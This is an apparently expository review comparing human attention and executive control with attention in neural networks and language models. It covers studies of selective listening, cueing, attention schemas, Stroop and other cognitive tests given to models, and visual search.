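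Held, Goris and Braem (2026), in *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability*, found some support for this among 412 people who alternated between two tasks. Participants chose to switch more often after earning larger rewards on trials that required a switch, and the habit was hard to unlearn when the rewards reversed. People with an autism diagnosis or strong autistic traits generally had less interference from the other task's rule but lost more time when they switched. A trade-off between stability and flexibility would produce this pattern, but a difference between groups does not show that making one person more stable would make them less flexible.

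*Task-control adaptation in task switching* notes that researchers debate whether there is a general trade-off. A study by Davide Gheza and Wouter Kool (2025), summarised by Washington University in St. Louis, gives one reason for doubt. Participants chose between two stimuli that varied in shape, colour, border and direction of motion. Any one of these features could be the target, while the other three were distractions. After a difficult trial, participants mostly changed how much they attended to the feature that had distracted them, not how much they attended to the target. They remained open to the other features.

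A single basin whose depth protects equally against every distraction cannot produce that result. People can apparently become more resistant to one distractor without becoming more resistant to everything else. There may still be a trade-off when the distractor becomes relevant, because its suppression must then be undone.

### A network that follows one voice

To find out whether attention gains can account for real behaviour, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, trained a network to follow one talker among several. It works in three steps:

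1. The network hears a cue, two seconds of the target talker speaking alone. At each stage, it averages the activity of every feature over time and stores the result.
2. A learned function turns these averages into gains, so that features that were strong in the cue get higher gains.
3. The network hears the target talker mixed with other sounds, multiplies its features by the gains, and then normalises them. It must name the middle word that the target talker said, out of 800 possible words.

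The researchers trained ten versions of the network on about four million examples, without data on how people perform. On new recordings, the network was about as accurate as 195 listeners. Both did better when the other talker was of a different sex or spoke Mandarin, and when the voices came from different directions.

Like people, the network also sometimes reported a word from the wrong talker, and did so more often when the two talkers were of the same sex or the other voice was louder. Since the network was trained only to get the word right, this is good evidence that some of these errors come from the similarity of the voices rather than a lack of effort. People made them slightly more often, so lapses in concentration may explain some of the remaining errors.

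Griffith and colleagues then used the network to look for effects that researchers had not yet established in people. The network predicted that moving the other voice sideways would help much more than moving it up or down, and that a smaller separation would be enough when the target was straight ahead than when it was to one side. Experiments with 33 and 28 listeners confirmed both predictions. This supports the network more strongly than a match with known results would, because the researchers could not have adjusted it to fit data that did not yet exist.

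The gains themselves also mattered. The table shows the typical difference between each network's response rates and those of people, across all the experiments.

| Network | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|
| Gains at every stage, before normalisation | 0.074 |
| Gains only on the sound input | 0.134 |
| No gains, with the cue as additional input | 0.164 |
| Gains after normalisation | 0.172 |
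| Gains only at the last stage | 0.219 |

The best version applies gain and normalisation in the same order as Reynolds and Heeger's model. In this version, the target's advantage over the other voice became clear only in the later stages, as in the human auditory cortex. But the version with gains only at the last stage did worst, so early gains evidently help even before their effect is visible. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network without gains could probably learn to imitate them.

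### A cueing benefit without an attention mechanism

People usually respond better to a target when a cue has shown them where to expect it. In an experiment with 39 people, *Neural correlates of the deployment of spatial attention* found that responses were 51 milliseconds faster and 3% more accurate at the cued location. Psychologists often treat this benefit as a sign that attention has moved to that location.

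Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein showed in 2024 that a network can have such a benefit without any built-in attention. *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) describes the experiment. A convolutional network had to detect a tilted line, the target, on the left or right of an image. A box appeared on one side, and when there was a target, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The trained network detected targets more accurately when they were inside the box.

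The reason is that a target is four times as likely to be inside the box as outside it, so even a system that sees both sides equally well should need less evidence on the side with the box. In a 2025 study, the researchers examined 1.8 million artificial neurons across ten of the networks to find out how the benefit arose. Some neurons responded to the combination of box and target, which helps when the target is in the box but is of little use when it is not. Other types combined the two locations in ways that nobody had reported in animals, and the researchers then found two of these types in existing recordings from mice.

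Chapman and Denison doubt that this explains most human attention. People can follow a new instruction, such as to look for a blue car, without thousands of training examples. An early cue also helps them in experiments where a later signal always indicates which location to report. The early cue gives no useful information about the answer, so a network with unlimited capacity would gain nothing from using it. The human benefit is evidence that attention changes how well the brain processes the stimulus, not only how it decides.

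### Networks that model their own attention

According to attention schema theory, the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control attention and predict what other people will attend to. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested this with small image transformers. Some had an extra module, the schema, that learned to predict the network's own attention and could switch off some of its weights.

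In the first test, one network judged whether a pattern of attention from another network was real or scrambled. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the pattern | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Network without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the network being judged. Farrell and colleagues conclude that learning to predict its own attention made that network's attention more regular. But the schema module also set some weights to zero before the researchers used them, so a simpler explanation is that scrambling may be easier to detect in a pattern with many zeros. A control network that set weights to zero in the same way, but wasn't trained to predict its own attention, would distinguish between the two explanations.

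In another test, pairs of networks coloured an image together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs earned an average reward of 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. But the schema did not significantly improve how well the networks classified images. These experiments suggest that a schema helps networks coordinate, but they do not show whether it would help a transformer ignore distractors.

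### How transformers differ

Unlike human vision, a standard transformer has no fixed limit on how many tokens it can process within its input window, though sparse and linear attention layers do impose limits. Selection is still imperfect. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-2 attention head becomes less able to distinguish tokens as it selects more of them.

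Standard transformers also have no separate alerting signal comparable to the release of norepinephrine across the brain. An unexpected sentence passes through the same layers as any other. This may affect how distractible they are, but that is an inference. A trained model might learn to represent surprise in its residual stream and use it as a similar signal.

Goals also reach brains and language models differently. Lindsay reports that prefrontal areas of the brain seem to provide the signals that direct attention, and that these areas respond less to distractors than the areas that register salience do. A language model receives both instructions and distractors as tokens, and both can influence the vector from which an attention head computes its query. *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts transformers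 with an image network whose attention weights depend only on the task. A distractor in the image cannot change those weights, but they still favor it if it shares features with the target.

Transformers may be easier to distract because goals and distractors share a channel, but this is also an inference. People receive instructions through their eyes and ears too, and must then hold on to them while other things compete. The closest test comes from Griffith and colleagues, who gave one network the cue as additional input instead of as gains. That network generally performed worse than the one with gains, but it had no self-attention layers and received the cue through separate channels.

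## How models perform on human attention tests

If language models are easy to distract because goals and distractors share a channel, they should do badly on tests in which the wrong response is also the habitual one. Psychologists use such tests to measure executive control, the ability to follow a task's goal despite a stronger habit. The best known is the Stroop task from the 1930s, in which people see a word such as "blue" printed in red ink and have to name the ink colour. People are so practised at reading that "blue" comes to mind first. This slows them down when the word and ink colour don't match, though they still get most answers right.

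### Naming colours in longer lists

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the Stroop task to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (PNAS Nexus, June 2026). Each image contained a list of coloured words, and the model had to read the words or name their colours.

GPT-4o and Claude both did well on short lists of colour words and failed on long ones. When no word matched its colour, GPT-4o was 91% accurate with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40, according to the journal's press release, EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy fell to 24% with 40 words. With 20 words, GPT-4o was 22% accurate and Claude was 76% accurate, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched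 ones dropped to nearly zero.

These models were already old when the paper came out. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) had described the same decline in an abstract posted with their *Supplementary Materials* in January 2025. In September 2025 they ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and according to TechRadar they found only slight improvements.

The researchers concluded that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long inputs, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. They argue that transformers need a separate mechanism for executive control, like the one people have.

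### Whether attention layers are to blame

According to the abstract, accuracy stayed excellent when every word matched its colour. A model that only reads the words would also get every matching item right, so this result does not show that the models kept track of the colours.

Coloured strings of Xs are a better control because they contain no word to read. In *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), Patel says the models named the colours of these strings almost perfectly. The models could evidently distinguish the colours, so the meaning of the words must have caused many of their errors. The near-zero scores in mixed lists also suggest that the models were reading the words rather than guessing. Guessing among five colours would give a score of about 20%, whereas reading every word would make every mismatched item wrong.

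But a model can start reading the words instead of naming their colours for several reasons. One is that each answer it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In a mixed list, the right answer to every matching item is the word itself, so the model's output starts to look like a transcript of the list, and training rewards continuing a transcript. A single early mistake in a mismatched list could have the same effect. The control does not rule this out, because strings of Xs cannot start such a pattern. Asking for only the colour of the thirty-seventh word would help, because the model would have no earlier answers to imitate.

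The researchers observed only the models' answers and did not alter any attention layer, so they could not trace the errors to attention. Patel argues that attention can only weaken the habit of reading, whereas executive control would block it. But if one attention score is far enough above the others, softmax makes the other weights negligible, and a gate can shut off a head's output almost completely.

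Patel also said the models could probably learn to handle longer lists with more training data. He would regard that as a task-specific skill, not general control. But if more data would fix the problem without changing the architecture, the test does not show that the architecture makes the failure unavoidable.

TechRadar gives human accuracy as about 95% in tests of up to an hour. Because that figure is for long sessions rather than for images of 5, 10, 20 and 40 words, it does not show how people and models compare on lists of equal length.

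GPT-5 can solve the task perfectly in its "Thinking" mode by writing a program that reads the colours from the image. Patel considers this cheating, like a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading the words. He is right if the test is meant to show whether the network can suppress reading by itself, but the program is a legitimate way for the whole system to follow the instruction.

### Larger models and repeated conflicts

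Other studies suggest that the failure depends on a model's size and on what came earlier in its input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on 4,410 items from seven tasks, including the Stroop task. Conflicting information lowered accuracy in every task, but larger models resolved the conflicts better. This is evidence against the idea that all transformers share the same limit, although a larger model could still fail on a long enough list.

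People also do better on a mismatched item when the item before it was mismatched too, apparently because the first conflict makes them more alert. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* reports the same pattern in 12 of 13 models. The exception was the best-performing model, which may have had no room to improve.

This behaviour resembles human adaptation and seems to conflict with the claim that transformers cannot strengthen control when interference rises. But if the earlier items and answers stay in the model's input, the cause could simply be ordinary learning from examples in the prompt. A correct answer to a matching item fits both "read the word" and "name the colour", while a correct answer to a mismatched item fits only the second, so the mismatched item is a clearer example of the task.

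### Stroop, flanker and go/no-go as text

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, converted 13 psychological tests to text and gave them to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. They compared the results with published data from people who took the original tests. All but three models answered without reasoning first.

In the text version of the Stroop task, a written label states the word's colour in place of coloured ink, so an item might give the word as "red" and its colour as "blue". The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% when the two agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word instead of its colour 37.6% of the time, which accounts for about five-sixths of their errors.

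Two other tests measure related abilities. In the flanker task, the model reports which way the middle arrow in a row points, while the arrows around it may point the other way. In the go/no-go task, it must respond to one colour and not to any other. The table shows how much conflict raised the error rate in the first two tests, in percentage points, and how often participants responded to a no-go colour in the third. The "passing models" did better than chance on a basic check for that test.

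| Test | People | All 54 models | Passing models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, added errors | 5.1 | 37.1 | 39.9 (51 models) | 9.4 |
| Flanker, added errors | 5.9 | 12.5 | 37.8 (18 models) | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go, wrong responses | 21.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% (45 models) | 0% |

The flanker average for all 54 models is misleading. Only 18 did better than chance when every arrow pointed the same way, and a model that is guessing cannot get much worse when the arrows conflict. Among those 18, conflicting arrows reduced performance about as much as conflict did in the Stroop task.

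The larger models showed much less interference on the Stroop task, but there were only nine of them. Their interference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 14 points higher than people's. Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and Stroop interference across all 54 models once they accounted for model families.

People make mistakes on the go/no-go test largely because they have to respond quickly. The text version has no time limit, so the larger models' perfect score does not show that they have better inhibition than people.

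The text version also changes what the Stroop task measures. A person can read the label "blue", so the habit of reading no longer favours the wrong answer. People might therefore make even fewer errors on this version than on the original, but Hou and colleagues did not test any people. The models often pick the wrong one of two written items, which is closer to confusing competing text in a prompt than to failing to suppress reading.

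### Long memory and poor selection

The models' results on memory tests were just as uneven. When repeating nine digits in order, they got 75.0% of the lists right, compared with 32.7% for people. When repeating three digits backwards, they got 61.1% right, compared with 96.1% for people. The first result does not mean that the models have a larger working memory, because the digits stayed in the prompt and the models could copy them.

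The 2-back test requires selecting an item by its position. The model sees a series of letters and has to say whether the latest one matches the letter two places earlier. In the series G, V, G, the third letter is a match. Models wrongly reported a match for 32.8% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Models also reported a match only 4.8 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, which are letters chosen to look like matches. The difference for people was 36.7 points. Only the three models that reasoned before answering did better than people on this measure.

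Size did not solve this problem. The nine largest models wrongly accepted ordinary letters even more often than the average model.

A transformer can attend to a token at a chosen distance, as D'Angelo and colleagues' small networks did. The poor 2-back scores must therefore come at least partly from what the models learned or how they interpreted the instructions. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed n-back tests because they misunderstood the task.

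It is also unclear whether "executive control" names a single ability in these models. If it did, a model's score on one control task should help predict its scores on the others. Hou and colleagues tested this for all their groups of tasks, including working memory and cognitive control. Adding scores from the same group reduced the error in predicting an unfamiliar model family's results by only 3%. This could be due to chance, since about 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well. A low Stroop score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks control in general, though the result does not prove that the psychological groups are meaningless for models.

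### Finding one object among many

Visual search tests selection when there is no strong habit to overcome. People look for a target among other items, and researchers measure how reaction time changes with the number of items. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, so adding more black Ts barely slows the search. A red T among black Ts and red Ls takes longer to find as the display grows, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. Psychologists call the first feature search and the second conjunction search.

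Conjunction search requires binding, or representing which colour belongs to which shape. A network that recorded only "red", "black", "T" and "L" could not distinguish an image of a red T and a black L from one of a black T and a red L. A vision transformer can keep the objects separate by storing their features in different tokens, but it has to preserve the pairings when later layers combine information from many tokens.

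*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Campbell and colleagues that vision-language models became less accurate at conjunction search as displays grew. Campbell's group attributed this and similar failures to the binding problem.

In *I Spy with My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B which quarter of an image contained a target digit. The target was a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o found it 85% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. When GPT-4o had to use shape, or shape and colour together, its accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew. Claude showed a weaker version of this pattern, and Llama did poorly throughout.

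GPT-4o also resembled people in a subtler test that used shaded circles that looked like lit spheres. It found the odd one out 73% of the time when that sphere was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above. People notice objects lit from below more easily too, probably because light usually comes from above. A model could learn the same expectation from photographs, without searching the image as a person does.

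Burden and colleagues improved GPT-4o's conjunction search by fine-tuning the model on images in which only the digit's shape identified the target. Ten examples helped a little, and 100 or 1,000 helped much more. Accuracy also improved on displays with 50 to 99 distractors, although the training images never had more than 49. It was still lower than in feature search, but the original weakness was clearly not a fixed limit of the architecture.

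### Similar errors from different strategies

Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison by giving the same images to 1,250 people and three Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. The task was to decide whether a display of 4 to 256 objects contained a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional version.

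Searches that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. Across 18 combinations of search type and dimension, the rank correlation between their error rates was 0.82, and the correlation between people's reaction times and the models' error rates was 0.91. When the target had a unique colour, the models' error rates were below 5%. In the hardest conjunction searches with many objects, they were 40% to 50%, close to guessing.

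People and models may search in different ways even when the correlation between them is high. Similar objects are harder to tell apart for almost any system that works from an image, so different methods can produce the same order of difficulty.

One pair of conditions separates the methods better. Both displays had 128 objects, including the yellow square. The first also had 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares, while the second had 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. The second display has more kinds of distractor, but someone who considers only yellow objects has to check 43 of them instead of 65.

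The second condition was easier for people, as expected if they use this strategy, but harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models process the image in a single pass and so cannot filter it by colour and then examine what remains. This claim is too strong, because within a single pass an early layer of a transformer could mark the yellow objects and a later one could compare their shapes, much as a language model can shortlist documents partway through its layers. The results show only that these three models did not benefit from such a strategy.

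The models' errors also differed from people's when the target was absent. People took longer to decide that it was absent but were more accurate on those displays than when it was present. With 256 objects in the first condition, the models wrongly reported a target in more than half of the displays without one, but missed at most 9% of real targets. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that was not there. When the display became too complex, the models seem to have favoured one answer, which depended on the type of search.

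### Reasoning length in place of reaction time

People usually keep their accuracy high in visual search by taking more time. A reasoning model can do something similar by writing more before it answers, which a model without reasoning cannot do. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) therefore used the number of reasoning tokens in place of reaction time. The tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in any of these studies.

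Both models were 98% accurate at conjunction search with 32 letters, about the same as people. GPT-4o and OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini were close to chance. Therefore, not all vision-language models show the decline that earlier studies found, at least with displays of this size.

The table shows how much each extra letter increased reaction time or the number of reasoning tokens. The human data come from an earlier experiment that did not include the search for a T among Ls of the same colour.

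| Search | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, target present | 9.2 ms | 5.0 tokens | 0.9 tokens |
| Conjunction, target absent | 25.7 ms | 2.9 tokens | 0.1 tokens |
| T among Ls, target present | – | 3.8 tokens | about 0 |
| T among Ls, target absent | – | 12.5 tokens | about 0 |

In feature search, larger displays added almost no tokens in any model, just as they add almost no time for people. In conjunction search, GPT-5.5's reasoning grew longer as the display got larger. Blurring the letters slightly did not increase the number of tokens, so difficulty making out small letters was not the main reason.

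Wick emphasises that GPT-5.5 spent more tokens per item when the target was present, whereas people spend more time per item when it is absent, because they have to check the whole display. This reversal depends on the display, however. In the search for a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human order, and each item added more than three times as many tokens when the target was absent as when it was present.

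It is also doubtful that models and people differ in counting targets. When asked how many Ts were in a display, Claude was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. Wick contrasts this accuracy with people's tendency to miss further targets after finding the first. But no display contained more than four Ts, and the study did not test people on the same displays.

Claude's results show the main weakness of counting tokens. The model controls the length of its reasoning, and it typically used about five tokens in conjunction search. It may have done the search within its layers, which a token count doesn't measure. A model might also write more about a crowded image because there is more to describe.

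Skipping reasoning sometimes led Claude to make errors. When asked whether a display of only vertical bars contained a tilted one, it answered correctly in 51 of 100 cases and reported a tilted bar in the other 49. When asked whether a display of only tilted bars contained a vertical one, it was right in 96 of 100. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on either question, but it used a median of 241 tokens on the first and 69 on the second.

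Both models had trouble confirming that there was no tilted bar when all the bars were vertical. People should find this easy, because a tilted bar among vertical ones pops out for them. The wording may have contributed, because one question mentioned a tilted bar and the other a vertical bar. Wick proposes varying the wording and giving every model the same fixed amount of reasoning. This test could show whether Claude fails to see that all the bars are vertical or just answers too soon. It would also be worth running on the flagship models released since June 2026, which none of these studies includes.
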